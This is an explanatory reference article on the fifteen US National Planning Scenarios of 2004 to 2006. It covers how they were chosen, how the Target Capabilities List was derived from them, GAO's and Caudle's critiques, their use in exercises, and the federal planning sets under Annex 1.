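# The Fifteen National Planning Scenarios and Fixed Scenario Sets in Emergency Preparedness

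## The fifteen scenarios and how they were chosen

The National Planning Scenarios are fifteen descriptions of imaginary catastrophes, including a nuclear explosion in an American city, an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a cyberattack. The US government wrote them between 2004 and 2006 to work out what emergency services, hospitals and public agencies would need to be able to do in such events. Twelve describe attacks and three describe natural events: the pandemic, the earthquake and a hurricane.

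A planning scenario is a hypothetical event with stated consequences, such as the number of people killed, the number left homeless, and how long a port stays closed. The writer fixes these consequences so that planners can calculate from them. The scenario is not a forecast, and the calculations are useful even if that exact event never happens. The fifteen scenarios formed a fixed scenario set, which is a short official list that seldom changes and that many organisations plan against.

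### Why the government wanted one list

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, and appropriated roughly $3.6 billion for the 2005 budget year to help state and local governments prepare. But there was no agreement on how much preparedness was enough. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, described states that had identified their threats and critical assets, by some accounts without the federal guidance they needed. It also cited a February 2005 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, that the lack of clear guidance was hindering local officials' efforts to set spending priorities.

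President George W. Bush had already ordered a remedy in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8, of 17 December 2003. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to write a national preparedness goal with "measurable readiness priorities and targets", and to weigh the threat and size of attacks and disasters against the resources needed to deal with them. Setting such targets requires assumptions about the emergency. For example, planners cannot judge whether a hospital has enough beds until someone specifies a number of casualties.

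The officials who wrote the list worried that if each agency supplied its own scenarios, two agencies rehearsing the same kind of event would assume very different consequences and reach very different conclusions about what they needed. According to Bea, state and local officials generally supported the new system, but some were uneasy, apparently because federal preparedness money would depend on compliance starting in the 2006 budget year.

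### Who wrote it, and the versions

The list came from the Scenarios Working Group of the Homeland Security Council, which coordinated domestic security policy in the White House. Janet Benini, the council's director of response and planning, led the group. The appendix to *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) names about seventy other members, from agencies including the Defense Department, the Agriculture Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA. All of them worked for the federal government. State and local representatives served as reviewers.

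The technical estimate behind the nuclear scenario is dated 10 February 2004, less than eight weeks after the directive. The council had summaries of all fifteen scenarios that year, and Bea reprinted them in a table in his briefing of 10 March 2005. The full text was still confidential when several states, including Hawaii, accidentally posted the draft on their public websites. The New York Times first reported the postings on the evening of 15 March. The next day the Associated Press, in *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005), quoted a department spokesman, Brian Roehrkasse, who confirmed the accident and said the department would publish the document in the coming months.

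After that the text was easy to find. Inside Defense, a trade publication, found two versions from April 2005 on open websites, number 20.1 at the Washington Post and number 20.2 at the State of Oregon. It also found a version from March 2006, number 21.3, on the site of Florida's emergency management division, with "For Official Use Only" still printed at the top of its pages. The Pentagon, by contrast, guarded its own planning scenarios closely.

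The fifteen events stayed the same from 2004 to 2006, but their details changed. Deaths from plague rose from 2,500 to 9,553. The pandemic scenario went from 87,000 deaths to two alternatives, one with 209,000 deaths and one with 1.9 million. The anthrax attack covered five cities in the draft that the Associated Press described and one city in version 21.3, with a toll of about 13,200 in both. The earthquake went from magnitude 7.2 to a 7.5 followed hours later by an 8.0, but the death toll remained 1,400, which suggests that nobody recalculated it. The nerve-agent attack shrank from three office buildings to one, but the paragraph on property damage still counts three buildings as a total loss, probably because several people revised the document at different times.

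### The list

The figures below come from version 21.3, except in the rows for food contamination and animal disease. Those two rows use the 2004 figures that Bea reprinted, which don't include recovery times.

| No. | Scenario | Projected casualties | Economic cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear detonation | Hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Years |
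| 2 | Anthrax attack | About 13,000 deaths and injuries | Billions | Months |
| 3 | Pandemic influenza | Moderate: 209,000 deaths, 865,000 hospitalised. Severe: 1.9 million deaths, 9.9 million hospitalised | $181 billion in health-related costs (moderate version); no overall estimate | Several months to over a year |
| 4 | Plague attack | 9,553 deaths, 28,383 illnesses | Millions | Weeks |
| 5 | Blister agent attack | 150 deaths, 70,000 hospitalised | $500 million | Weeks; many long-term health effects |
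| 6 | Toxic industrial chemicals attack | 350 deaths, 1,000 hospitalised | Billions | Months |
| 7 | Nerve agent attack | 5,700 deaths, 300 injuries | $300 million | 3 to 4 months |
| 8 | Chlorine tank explosion (attack) | 17,500 deaths, 10,000 severe injuries, 100,000 hospitalised | Millions | Weeks |
| 9 | Major earthquake | 1,400 deaths, 18,000 hospitalised | Hundreds of billions | Months to years |
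| 10 | Major hurricane | 1,000 deaths, 5,000 hospitalised | Billions | Months to years |
| 11 | Radiological attack ("dirty bombs") | 180 deaths, 270 injuries and 20,000 people contaminated at each of three sites | Up to billions | Months to years |
| 12 | Bombings | About 100 deaths, 450 hospitalised | Millions | Weeks to months |
| 13 | Food contamination (attack) | 300 deaths, 400 hospitalised (2004 figures) | Millions (2004 figure) | None given in 2004 |
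| 14 | Foot-and-mouth disease (attack on livestock) | No human casualties (2004 figure) | Hundreds of millions (2004 figure) | None given in 2004 |
| 15 | Cyberattack | None directly | Hundreds of millions | Months |

Some of these summary figures differ from those in the full text of the scenarios. The summary of the bombing scenario gives about 100 deaths, but the deaths at the five sites in the full text add up to 66. The summary of the toxic industrial chemicals scenario gives 350 deaths, but in the full text 350 people receive a lethal exposure and half of them die. Fires, panic and direct contact with chemicals bring the total to about 200. For the severe pandemic, the summary gives 9.9 million people hospitalized and the full text gives 8.5 million.

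The cost column is even less precise, and Bea asked how a town or a state could test its preparedness against such vague losses. That is a fair question about measurement, but an order of magnitude is often enough to decide what kind of response an event requires. Errors of the size just described would not turn a local emergency into a national one.

### How the planners chose

The working group wanted the smallest number of credible scenarios that would establish the range of things a response might require. It therefore did not simply choose the fifteen worst events, and it acknowledged leaving out some events that would kill or injure a great many people.

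The scenarios are also not the fifteen most likely. The group noted that people had ranked scenarios by probability, casualties, damage or social disruption, depending on the ranking's purpose, but it adopted none of these schemes. It said nobody could predict which of the two pandemics was more likely. The numbering does not follow severity either, since the chlorine explosion, with 17,500 deaths, is listed three places after the blister agent, with 150.

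The aim of covering a range explains much of the apparent repetition. Anthrax and plague are both bacterial attacks on a city, but they require different responses. Anthrax spores persist, so the authorities face a clean-up that may cost billions of dollars. Plague bacteria soon die in heat and sunlight, but the disease spreads from person to person and by the fourth day has reached eleven countries besides the United States and Canada. The hard decisions therefore concern quarantine and travel. The blister agent kills few people but sends 70,000 to hospital. The nerve agent kills 95 per cent of the people in a building and leaves only a few hundred patients, but it also kills fire and ambulance crews the city needs.

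The case for including both industrial-chemical scenarios is weaker. In each, 5 per cent of the people downwind receive a potentially lethal dose, half of those die, and another 15 per cent need hospital treatment. The chlorine scenario applies these fractions to 700,000 people and the other applies them to 7,000. This hundredfold difference affects whether hospitals can cope, so the second scenario has some use. But the working group asserted that fifteen scenarios was the minimum and gave readers no way to check that fourteen would have been too few.

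The group's minimal list omitted, among other things, nuclear power plant accidents, industrial and transport accidents, and frequently occurring natural disasters. The group left out power plant accidents because federal regulations already required robust emergency planning for every plant, involving the full range of response organisations, and because such an accident would not generalise to other kinds of facility, such as a chemical works. The first reason implies that even a dangerous event could stay off the list if the country had already prepared for it. The draft National Preparedness Goal, which Bea quoted, used similar reasoning to explain why scenarios involving weapons of mass destruction predominated, a balance that people questioned from the outset. It said these scenarios posed the gravest threat and generally needed capabilities for which the country was least prepared.

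Floods are missing for different reasons, probably two. Ordinary floods fall under "frequently occurring natural disasters", and the hurricane scenario already includes a catastrophic flood. A 20-foot storm surge overtops the flood defences, rivers in several states reach record levels, and rescuers can reach people stranded on rooftops only by boat or helicopter. A separate flood scenario would have required little that the hurricane scenario did not. The group never wrote down a rule against such overlap, but one follows from wanting as few scenarios as possible. Agencies could still write and rehearse their own scenarios.

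### The common format

Each scenario opens with a summary box, the source of most of the table above, and then follows the same outline. An overview describes the events. A section on planning considerations covers the place, the timeline, the weather where it matters, and the planning assumptions, which are values and conditions taken as given, such as a death rate or a warning time. It also describes the work involved in each mission area, such as victim care, evacuation or criminal investigation. Version 21.3 has ten mission areas, compared with eight in the draft that Bea described. The last section, on implications, covers secondary hazards, deaths and injuries, property, services, the economy and long-term health.

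The earthquake scenario shows how a planner gets from this outline to a requirement. The shocks strike a metropolitan region of about ten million people. The scenario assumes that the port closes for a month, the major airports close for about ten days, and large parts of the population have no electricity or drinking water for the same ten days. Under "implications", the planner finds more than 100,000 injured people, of whom 18,000 need a hospital bed. Only 23 of the region's 196 hospitals are working at better than half capacity, which leaves about 8,800 beds, some of them already occupied. More than 9,000 people therefore need a bed somewhere else while the airports are shut and landslides and fallen bridges block the main roads. Someone has to decide where to put field hospitals, which patients to move first and by what route, and none of this reasoning depends on an earthquake of exactly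 that size ever occurring.

Most of the scenarios name no location, so that planners can fit them to their own cities. The nuclear scenario uses Washington, DC, as a worked example and gives a rule for transferring the immediate casualties elsewhere:

casualties in the new city = casualties in Washington × (population density of the new city ÷ population density of Washington)

The rule comes with a table of densities for twenty large cities. The calculation used a daytime density for Washington, which includes commuters, but the densities for the other cities are night-time ones, so a planner who divides another city's density by Washington's will get a result that is too low.

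The attackers go by an invented name, the "Universal Adversary", which stands for whatever perpetrator a scenario needs. In some scenarios they are radical religious groups, and in the cyberattack they are an organisation with its own joint military and intelligence team. The department put its detailed material on the adversary into separate volumes for people who worked on prevention. The main volume was for responders, who could work largely from an attack's consequences.

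The working group also included a disclaimer that neither the intelligence agencies nor law enforcement knew of any credible, specific intelligence that anyone was planning such attacks, or that any known terrorist group had the weapons in question. Officials repeated the first point to the Associated Press when the draft leaked. The disclaimer is useful to readers of the full text because some of the scenarios include fictional intelligence reports written in the present tense.

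### The first step of capability-based planning

A capability is the ability to carry out a defined function, such as mass vaccination, to a stated level. *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a 2005 federal fact sheet, defines it in terms of people who have the plans, organisation, equipment, training and practice to achieve the outcome. By this definition, a warehouse full of vaccine is part of a capability only when there are staff who have practised giving it to a city's population.

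Capability-based planning is planning under uncertainty, in which a government builds abilities that would be useful in many events rather than relying entirely on a response to one predicted event. The working group argued for it partly on grounds of cost. No country can stay at the highest readiness for every possibility all the time, so it does better to choose abilities that will serve in many emergencies. The group saw the same functions recur across the fifteen scenarios. Whether the cause was a bomb or an earthquake, responders had to move quickly, coordinate their work, treat mass casualties and help people who had lost their homes.

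The fifteen scenarios were part of capabilities-based planning from the start. *National Planning Scenarios* described them as "a first step in the capabilities-based planning process". The fact sheet had laid out the sequence a year earlier, with the caution that the scenarios were "not intended to be exhaustive or predictive". The scenarios illustrate the scope and complexity of major events, the Universal Task List sets out the jobs that such events create, and the Target Capabilities List describes the abilities that federal, state, local and tribal governments should build, and to what level. The first version of the Target Capabilities List, in 2005, had 36 entries.

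## From scenarios to tasks and capabilities

Planners at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) derived the 36 entries of the Target Capabilities List from the fifteen scenarios. They listed the tasks that each scenario would create, merged the lists, picked out the critical tasks and grouped these into capabilities. They then intended to set a target level for each capability, higher for a large city than for a small town.

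### The steps

DHS's *National Preparedness Guidance* (2005) divided the process into ten steps. Steps 1 to 6 were carried out nationally and ended with the target levels. In steps 7 to 9, each state, city or agency would compare what it had with its target and decide how to spend money on the gaps. In step 10, DHS would assess the whole country's preparedness. DHS took the method from the Defense Department and adapted its process chart from one by Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military.

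Sharon Caudle, an assistant director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced the drafts of the task list in her master's thesis, *Homeland Security and Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005). After a workshop in June 2004, the department circulated a draft task list for each scenario except the cyberattack. The anthrax list, for example, included keeping an inventory of state and local resources and arranging mutual aid between governments. The department then removed duplicates and combined the lists into the Universal Task List. By April 2005 it had rearranged this list twice, first by who would perform the tasks and then by mission (prevent, protect, respond and recover).

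Caudle put the April 2005 draft of the list at about 1,800 tasks, while GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report to Congress dated 11 July, gave the total as over 1,600. Each government was to decide who would do the tasks and how.

With advice from state and local agencies, the department chose about 300 critical tasks from this list. Responders must perform these tasks in a large event to reduce deaths and serious injuries, limit major property damage, or make a mission succeed. In an early trial with the bombing scenario, the department considered 71 of about 1,100 applicable tasks critical. One was finding, defusing and disposing of explosive devices. The planners noted that crews might have to do this in conditions such as smoke, unstable buildings and poor visibility, and defined the capability as bomb squads with the staff, equipment and certification to deploy.

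Of the 36 capabilities on the finished list, 21 concerned response, five prevention, five protection and three recovery. The other two, planning and communications that work across agencies, served all four missions. No capability was devoted to cyber security, although a cyberattack was one of the fifteen scenarios. The missing task list of June 2004 may be part of the reason. The closest capability was critical infrastructure protection, which covered virtual as well as physical systems.

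The last part of the national work was to decide how much of each capability the country needed and who should hold it. The department planned to sort jurisdictions into tiers by total population, population density and critical infrastructure, and to set target levels for each tier. A town did not have to own everything itself, because it could meet a target through an agreement with its neighbours or by arranging access to state or federal teams. In October 2004 the department told state and local officials that they could spend federal funds only on capabilities defined for their tier. But by July 2005 it had still not set the target levels, which it expected to publish that October. Until then a county could learn from the list which capabilities it should have, but not how much of each.

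### Pandemic influenza from scenario to capability

GAO used the pandemic scenario to illustrate the steps from scenario to capability. The scenario specifies the casualties, and the critical tasks that follow include coordinating public health and medical services, immunising people, and controlling the release of public information. Immunisation requires the capability called mass prophylaxis, which means giving preventive or protective treatment to a whole population. The desired outcome is to reach everyone affected in time to prevent deaths and injuries. The pandemic also requires other capabilities on the list, such as medical surge, which is care for more patients than hospitals can normally take, and isolation and quarantine.

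The capabilities derived from a scenario are not tied to the cause of the emergency. Mass prophylaxis, for example, is defined without reference to influenza, and the anthrax and plague scenarios also require it. A health department that has practised running clinics for one of these diseases has done much of the preparation for the others.

The definition does not include a number, and the number depends heavily on the scenario. In an invented example, a city of one million people would need to reach 500,000 people a day to treat everyone within two days of a biological attack, but about 14,000 a day to vaccinate everyone over ten weeks in a pandemic. The city would have to decide which rate to prepare for, which shows why the fifth step, setting the level, was harder than naming the capability.

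### The logic in symbols

The department described its method in words and flow charts. The formal version given here is this reference's own reconstruction. Let d(c,s) be the amount of capability c that scenario s requires. If the country wants to be ready for any one of the scenarios, the amount it needs is the largest that any of them requires:

R(c) = the maximum of d(c,s) over all scenarios s

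In the city example, R(c) is 500,000 people a day, the rate needed for the attack. A city that can meet this rate can also keep up with the pandemic. This agrees with the department's stated intention, reported by Caudle, that the Target Capabilities List would define levels sufficient for the impact of all the scenarios.

The rule assumes that emergencies come one at a time. If an earthquake might strike during a pandemic, planners have to add the two demands for hospital beds instead of taking the larger. British defence planners allowed for this by testing their forces against several operations at once.

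The maximum rule also gives a precise meaning to the working group's aim of using as few scenarios as possible. A scenario "covers" a capability if no other candidate requires more of it. The planner wants the fewest scenarios that together cover every capability, which is a set-cover problem. The table below gives an example with six candidate scenarios and five capabilities, using invented numbers from 0 (none needed) to 3 (a national effort).

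| Capability | Pandemic | Plague attack | Earthquake | Hurricane | Chemical attack A | Chemical attack B | Requirement | Scenarios that need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mass vaccination or treatment | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Shelter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Search and rescue | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Decontamination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

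Only the pandemic requires level 3 hospital care, so it has to be on the list, and it also covers mass vaccination. Only the earthquake requires level 3 search and rescue, and it also covers shelter. Adding either of the two chemical attacks covers decontamination, so three scenarios set the same requirements as all six. A computer can quickly solve this kind of problem for a few dozen candidate scenarios. Filling in the table is much harder, because someone has to estimate every entry.

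Restoring the plague attack, the hurricane and the second chemical attack to the table changes none of the requirements, so the only harm from duplicates is the time people spend writing and reading them. Leaving a scenario out matters only if it would have required more of something than every scenario on the list. Without the pandemic, the shorter list would understate the need for hospital care and omit mass vaccination.

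A missing row is hard to detect. If nobody proposes a long national power failure, for instance, the table may have no row for distributing fuel, and nobody reading the finished table will see a gap. Planners can apply the same test to any later candidate, including an AI scenario, by asking whether it raises a number in an existing row or adds a new row.

All this changes if officials set priorities by counting how many scenarios call for each capability. In the table, decontamination and search and rescue are each needed in two scenarios. If two more chemical attacks of the same size were added, decontamination would be needed in four, while search and rescue would stay at two. The requirements would be the same, but decontamination would look twice as important. On the real list, a capability needed only for attacks could score as high as twelve, while one needed only for natural disasters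 could score no higher than three, however many lives depended on it.

### The dispute over twelve attacks in fifteen

GAO recorded local officials' objections to the balance of the list. Between May 2004 and May 2005, its staff reviewed the department's plans and held structured interviews in ten states with state emergency officials and 69 first responder departments, covering police, fire, ambulance, public health and public works. The auditors chose the places for variety rather than at random, so they warned that the answers could not be generalized to all first responders.

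Some state and local officials, and some outside experts, told GAO auditors that the scenarios did not appear to reflect any assessment of risk. They questioned how plausible the scenarios were and why twelve of the fifteen were terrorist attacks. GAO did not say how many people held this view, and it did not assess whether the scenarios were appropriate.

Department officials replied that the scenarios' purpose did not require ranking them by risk. They had focused on consequences because the probability of an attack was so uncertain. They were also less worried about planning for natural disasters, for which they had long experience, actuarial data and known seasonal patterns.

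This is a good answer for the first six steps. Under the maximum rule, adding an attack has no effect unless it requires more of some capability than the other scenarios do, and the attack's probability is not used. Trying to rank the scenarios might also have stalled the work. *Building a Contingency Menu* (Goss, 2005) describes a series of exercises that the Defense Department ran in 2002 to clarify its responsibilities while the new department was being set up. The participants could not agree on which attacks were most likely. They settled on nine very broad scenarios, such as an attack on a port, and made little progress because they kept arguing about the scenarios themselves.

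The answer fails at step 9, when a government has too little money to reach every target and has to decide what to buy first. The maximum rule gives the amount of each capability that the country needs but not the order in which to build it. For that, officials need some estimate of probability. In the notation used above, with p(s) as the chance of scenario s in a given period:

value of one more unit of c = the sum, over all scenarios s, of p(s) × the loss that this unit would prevent in s

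GAO similarly pointed out that because the department had selected the scenarios without regard to their probability, it was unclear how it would rank the gaps they exposed. The department planned a system that would take risk into account when balancing investments, but it did not expect to have this fully in place before October 2008.

There is no sign that the department set priorities by counting scenarios. GAO judged that six of the seven national priorities the department announced in 2005 applied generally to all hazards. But the department did do some ranking. It chose the bombing scenario for its first trial, and Caudle reports that it directed grant recipients in the 2005 budget year to build capabilities against improvised explosives, which it considered a likely weapon in a terrorist attack. Officials therefore used a judgement of probability to decide where to begin, although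 they had declined to rank the scenarios by probability.

### How much the capabilities overlapped

If most capabilities serve in any emergency, the balance of the scenario list matters less. To test this, GAO read the department's definitions of all 36 capabilities and found that 30 applied to every kind of hazard and six only to terrorism. Department officials agreed. The six were critical infrastructure protection and the five prevention capabilities, such as intelligence analysis and terrorism investigation. But critical infrastructure protection also included measures that help in other emergencies, such as shatterproof glass, which protects people from storms as well as bombs.

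The department found that responders would have to perform about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks whatever the scenario. This figure is hard to check, because 80 per cent of 1,600 is 1,280, more than the roughly 1,100 tasks in the bombing trial. The department must have used a shorter draft or counted something narrower than the whole list.

An expert whom GAO consulted gave the more concrete example of the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, which combined five routines that emergency services already knew: those for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. The interviews also supported this view, though less strongly than the count of 30 in 36 might suggest. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said responding to terrorism was more similar than different, or very similar, to responding to other disasters.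 For recovery, 31 of 51 said the same, but for prevention, 29 of 52 said terrorism was more different than similar, or very different.

The count of 30 also gives every capability equal weight, regardless of its cost or how much of it an event requires. Decontamination counts as an all-hazards capability because a lorry can spill chemicals on a motorway, but a fire department equipped for that spill may not be able to decontaminate thousands of people after an attack. GAO acknowledged that attacks could require more capabilities at the same time, and more people and equipment for each. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the list would have looked similar with fewer attack scenarios, but it does not show that the target levels or spending would have been similar.

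### The emphasis of the grants

Most of the grant money was for terrorism. In the 2005 budget year Congress appropriated almost $2.4 billion for three grant programmes aimed at terrorist attacks and about $960 million for programmes covering all hazards. The largest of the three, the State Homeland Security Grant, had grown from about $109 million in 2001 to almost $1.1 billion. For 2006 the administration proposed cutting the main grant for fire departments, which covered fires of every kind, from $715 million to $500 million.

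When GAO asked whether DHS's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards, 31 of the 39 recipient departments that answered disagreed. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Others preferred equipment they could use every day, so that crews would stay proficient with it and it would not end up "rotting on the shelf", as one official put it. DHS said it had always allowed such dual use and had made the rules more flexible for 2005.

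The scenarios cannot have caused this emphasis, because Congress had written the terrorism requirement into all three programmes by October 2003, before the working group wrote its list. The presidential directive of that December also called for special emphasis on terrorism. The same political priority probably shaped both the grants and the list. The cause made little difference to a local fire chief, since both the money and twelve of the fifteen scenarios concerned attacks. The assurance that 30 of the 36 capabilities served every hazard did not provide funds for equipment such as flood boats.

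### Caudle's comparison with defence practice

In *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning*, Caudle (2005) compared the department's method with the military method it was based on, using material from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Caudle worked at GAO, so her criticism is not fully independent of the auditors', but she examined the planning method much more closely than they did.

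The Department of Homeland Security borrowed capability-based planning from the armed forces, which had adopted it to depend less on a short list of scenarios, but the department started from a fixed list of its own. For decades the Pentagon had planned for a few major wars, each described in detail at one point in time, and had treated these descriptions as specifications. A force that could fight those wars counted as adequate, which tended to justify existing programmes. Davis proposed varying each scenario widely, changing the enemy's strategy, the size of the forces and other assumptions, and looking for capabilities that were useful across the variations. Most of the fifteen homeland scenarios had a single set of numbers, and the pandemic scenario had only two.

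Caudle found that the homeland version poorly defined risk assessment, which defence planners used to decide what they could leave undone. Canada's defence department, for example, rated each capability high, medium or low. A high rating meant that Canadian forces had to be able to act effectively on their own, and a medium rating could mean that the government had knowingly accepted some risk. The homeland planners told states and cities to consider what was appropriate for them but gave them no comparable way to decide.

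The homeland version also had no planning horizons. All fifteen scenarios describe an event happening now, whereas Canada planned separately for the next five years, for five to fifteen years ahead, and for ten to thirty. Caudle warned that a government might buy a capability that suited the following year but was obsolete five years later.

Caudle criticised the lists themselves because the department had not stated which rules it was following. Australia's planners required each task to appear only once at any level of command, and the US military had developed its joint task list over fourteen years. The homeland planners produced their list in about one year, under deadlines set by the White House and Congress, and changed its categories as they went. Caudle acknowledged that specialists disagreed about whether strict hierarchies were useful.

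The speed also affected relations with the state and local officials who would have to use the lists. Consultants drafted large amounts of material, and the department then asked these officials to react to it. At a workshop in October 2004, participants overwhelmingly supported a national goal and standards, but many objected to the method. They feared that lawyers would treat the lists as a standard of care and sue towns that fell short of it, and they complained that every jurisdiction was required to prepare for attacks that most would probably never experience. The department replied the next month that jurisdictions should select only the tasks that fitted their roles. Goss reported the same resistance from city planners, who said that "one size does not fit all". He added that planning from scenarios produces plans only for the scenarios selected. That is true of response plans, but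 less so of capabilities, since a clinic set up for plague can also serve in a pandemic.

Caudle's most basic objection was that homeland security capability planning had no single, clear customer. In the armed forces, such planning serves a combatant commander, who has to carry out the mission and can say what is missing. The homeland version served a "homeland security community" ranging from federal departments to individual citizens. More than 87,000 state and local jurisdictions were potentially eligible for grants, and in rural areas the person responsible was often a volunteer, with outside help hours away. Caudle suggested treating the state and local officials who direct operations as the commanders. Otherwise, she feared, people would work through the lists to protect themselves and lose sight of results.

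She also reported an argument for reversing the order of the work, so that governments would first build capabilities for the more probable hazards, at a scale local budgets could sustain, and then expand them for catastrophes with regional and federal help. This order is compatible with the maximum rule, which sets the total the nation needs but not who holds it. The department meant its tiers to settle who holds what. The disagreement was over what to build first and how much of it a town should pay for.

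Caudle took her standard of comparison largely from military planning documents and presentations, which describe how a process should work. In a later study for Canada's defence research agency, *Implementing Capability Based Planning within the Public Safety and Security Sector*, Hales and Chouinard (2011) found that in practice the four countries had adopted the method to varying degrees, and that people still doubted whether it could be used to organise a government as well as to analyse its needs. Planners agreed on using several scenarios, but not on how many to use or how detailed to make them.

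Hales and Chouinard recommended comparing events by probability and consequence, the ranking the department had declined to attempt. They also pointed to morphological methods for checking a set of scenarios. A planner using such a method lists the ways emergencies can differ, such as cause, warning time and area affected, and looks for combinations that no scenario represents. This can reveal an event nobody has thought to propose, whereas a set-cover calculation can only choose among the scenarios it is given.

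## What a shared list was used for

Besides using the fifteen scenarios to derive capabilities, officials wanted agencies to rehearse the scenarios, write response plans for them, and use them to agree in advance on who would do what. All of this depends on everyone having the same list, and on the list staying much the same for several years. Agencies used the list in these ways, though less than officials had hoped. It is much harder to establish whether this made the country better prepared.

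### Exercises

An exercise can reveal only the shortages that its scenario creates. Suppose one agency rehearses a plague attack with 500 patients and another rehearses it with 28,000. The first may conclude that local hospitals can cope, and the second that patients will have to go to other states. Neither is wrong, but nobody can combine their findings into one account of what the country needs. If both use the same planning scenario, any remaining disagreement is about the response. *National Planning Scenarios* described this as a "mutual starting point".

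The same reasoning applies over time. If a city runs the same scenario in 2006 and 2009 and treats more patients the second time, it has probably improved, because the demand has not changed. Some of the improvement may come from knowing the scenario. But if the scenario has changed, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the city's performance.

The list changed what senior officials rehearsed, most clearly in a case that Matt Mayer and James Carafano described in late 2007 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. In the months before Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, the Homeland Security Council started its own series of cabinet-level exercises, which involved two nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions, followed by a Category 5 hurricane on the East Coast and a magnitude 8.0 earthquake on the West Coast. One senior official called the scenarios the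 "Book of Revelations". Such an exercise might show that the country needed 20,000 extra hospital beds for burn victims, with supplies and specialists, which no president would request and no Congress would fund. Most departments also lacked the staff to take part in both this series and the national exercise programme. DHS later merged the two and rebuilt the cabinet exercises on the fifteen scenarios, so that cabinet members could work through decisions they might actually face.

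Mayer had been acting head of the DHS grants and training office, which had run the national programme, so he was not a neutral witness to this rivalry. The White House's February 2006 report on Katrina called for scenarios that would stress the response system "to the breaking point". I think the two positions are closer than they sound. An exercise that breaks the system is useful if it shows officials which part fails first, but they learn little if everything fails at once.

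A shared scenario also cannot be the right size for everyone. Mayer and Carafano explained that a modest disaster gives the Pentagon little to do, while one large enough to need the Pentagon overwhelms the states before they can discover their own weaknesses. For the national exercise of October 2007, TOPOFF 4 (for "Top Officials"), planners therefore let the Pentagon run a separate, more extreme exercise alongside the main one.

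Many federal departments still ran exercises that did not use the list. Mayer and Carafano wanted the government to require every department to use it, partly because preparing a cabinet member for an exercise takes a lot of work. This requirement would have made results easier to compare, but it would also have kept departments from rehearsing events that the working group had deliberately left out, such as nuclear power plant accidents.

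Comparison over time also requires records, and these were poor. For GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009), auditors visited six states and collected 44 reports written after exercises. States were supposed to file such reports in a national database run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that had taken over preparedness in 2007. Only three of the 44 were in the database, all from one state. Twenty of the 44 used the target capabilities to assess performance, and 15 included a plan for correcting the problems found. FEMA could not give the auditors a complete list of exercises under its own programme. Its report on TOPOFF 4 was due within six months but had not appeared after fifteen. Officials said that report writers may face pressure not to identify weaknesses. The six states were not a representative sample, but the gaps in FEMA's own records affected the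 whole country.

### Federal plans and the eight scenario sets

After an exercise in September 2007, the Homeland Security Council concluded that senior officials needed detailed plans showing their options in a disaster. That December President Bush signed Annex 1 to the preparedness directive. The annex, which the government later repealed, required federal agencies to write plans for the scenarios using a common process. Joel Bagnal, a White House homeland security official quoted in EMS1's *Annex to Homeland Security Establishes U.S. National Planning System*, said it would significantly strengthen the country's preparedness "if properly implemented".

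Planners grouped the fifteen scenarios into eight sets. They put the four chemical attacks in one set, the four biological attacks in another, and the earthquake and hurricane in a third for natural disasters. The other five scenarios each had their own set. Agencies therefore did not have to write separate plans for chlorine and nerve agent, but the grouping also put anthrax in the same set as a cattle disease.

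For each set, the annex called for a chain of documents:

1. A strategic guidance statement sets out the priorities, the basic assumptions and the result the government wants.
2. A strategic plan, due within 90 days of the guidance, assigns roles and identifies the essential tasks and the capabilities they require.
3. A concept plan, due within another 180 days, explains how existing federal capabilities will work together and support state and local plans.
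4. Operational plans, due within another 120 days, commit each agency's people and equipment. An agency could add a tactical plan if it wanted one.

This timetable is a strong argument for a stable list. Even if every document was on time, 390 days would pass between approval of the guidance and the last operational plan. If the White House had issued substantially different scenarios every year, agencies would have had to start again before they finished. The exercise programme used a five-year schedule, which gave departments time to budget for taking part.

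GAO recorded how far the work had progressed by April 2009, sixteen months after the annex. The entries for the chemical set are derived from GAO's totals.

| Scenario set | Strategic guidance | Strategic plan | Concept plan | Operational plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Approved Aug 2008 | Approved Nov 2008 | Approved Apr 2009 | Begun Jan 2009 |
| Nuclear device | Approved Sept 2008 | Approved Jan 2009 | In review | Not begun |
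| Biological attack | Approved Jan 2009 | In review | In review | Not begun |
| Radiological attack | Approved Jan 2009 | In review | Not begun | Not begun |
| Chemical attack | In review | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun |
| Natural disasters | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun |
| Cyberattack | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun |
| Pandemic influenza | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun |

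Secretaries of Homeland Security had approved four of the eight guidance statements, two of the eight strategic plans and one of the eight concept plans. No agency had an approved operational plan. GAO counted 16 required operational plans by including only DHS and FEMA for each scenario set, and expected the true number to be higher.

By this count the scenarios required 40 documents, of which seven were complete. GAO also tracked 32 other federal emergency plans, of which 13 were complete. These 13 included all six of FEMA's regional hurricane plans and an earthquake plan for northern California, so the government had some plans for natural disasters even though planners had not begun the natural disasters set. But planning outside the scenarios was also running late, and none of FEMA's ten regional plans for all hazards was ready.

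The explosives set was roughly on schedule. The delay came mostly from the sets that came after it and from the common planning process, which was due within two months of the annex but took thirteen months to get presidential approval. Work on the pandemic guidance was not due to begin until August 2009, although a real influenza pandemic had started that spring. Planners may have left it until last because, as Mayer and Carafano reported, the White House had already made pandemics and hurricanes a priority.

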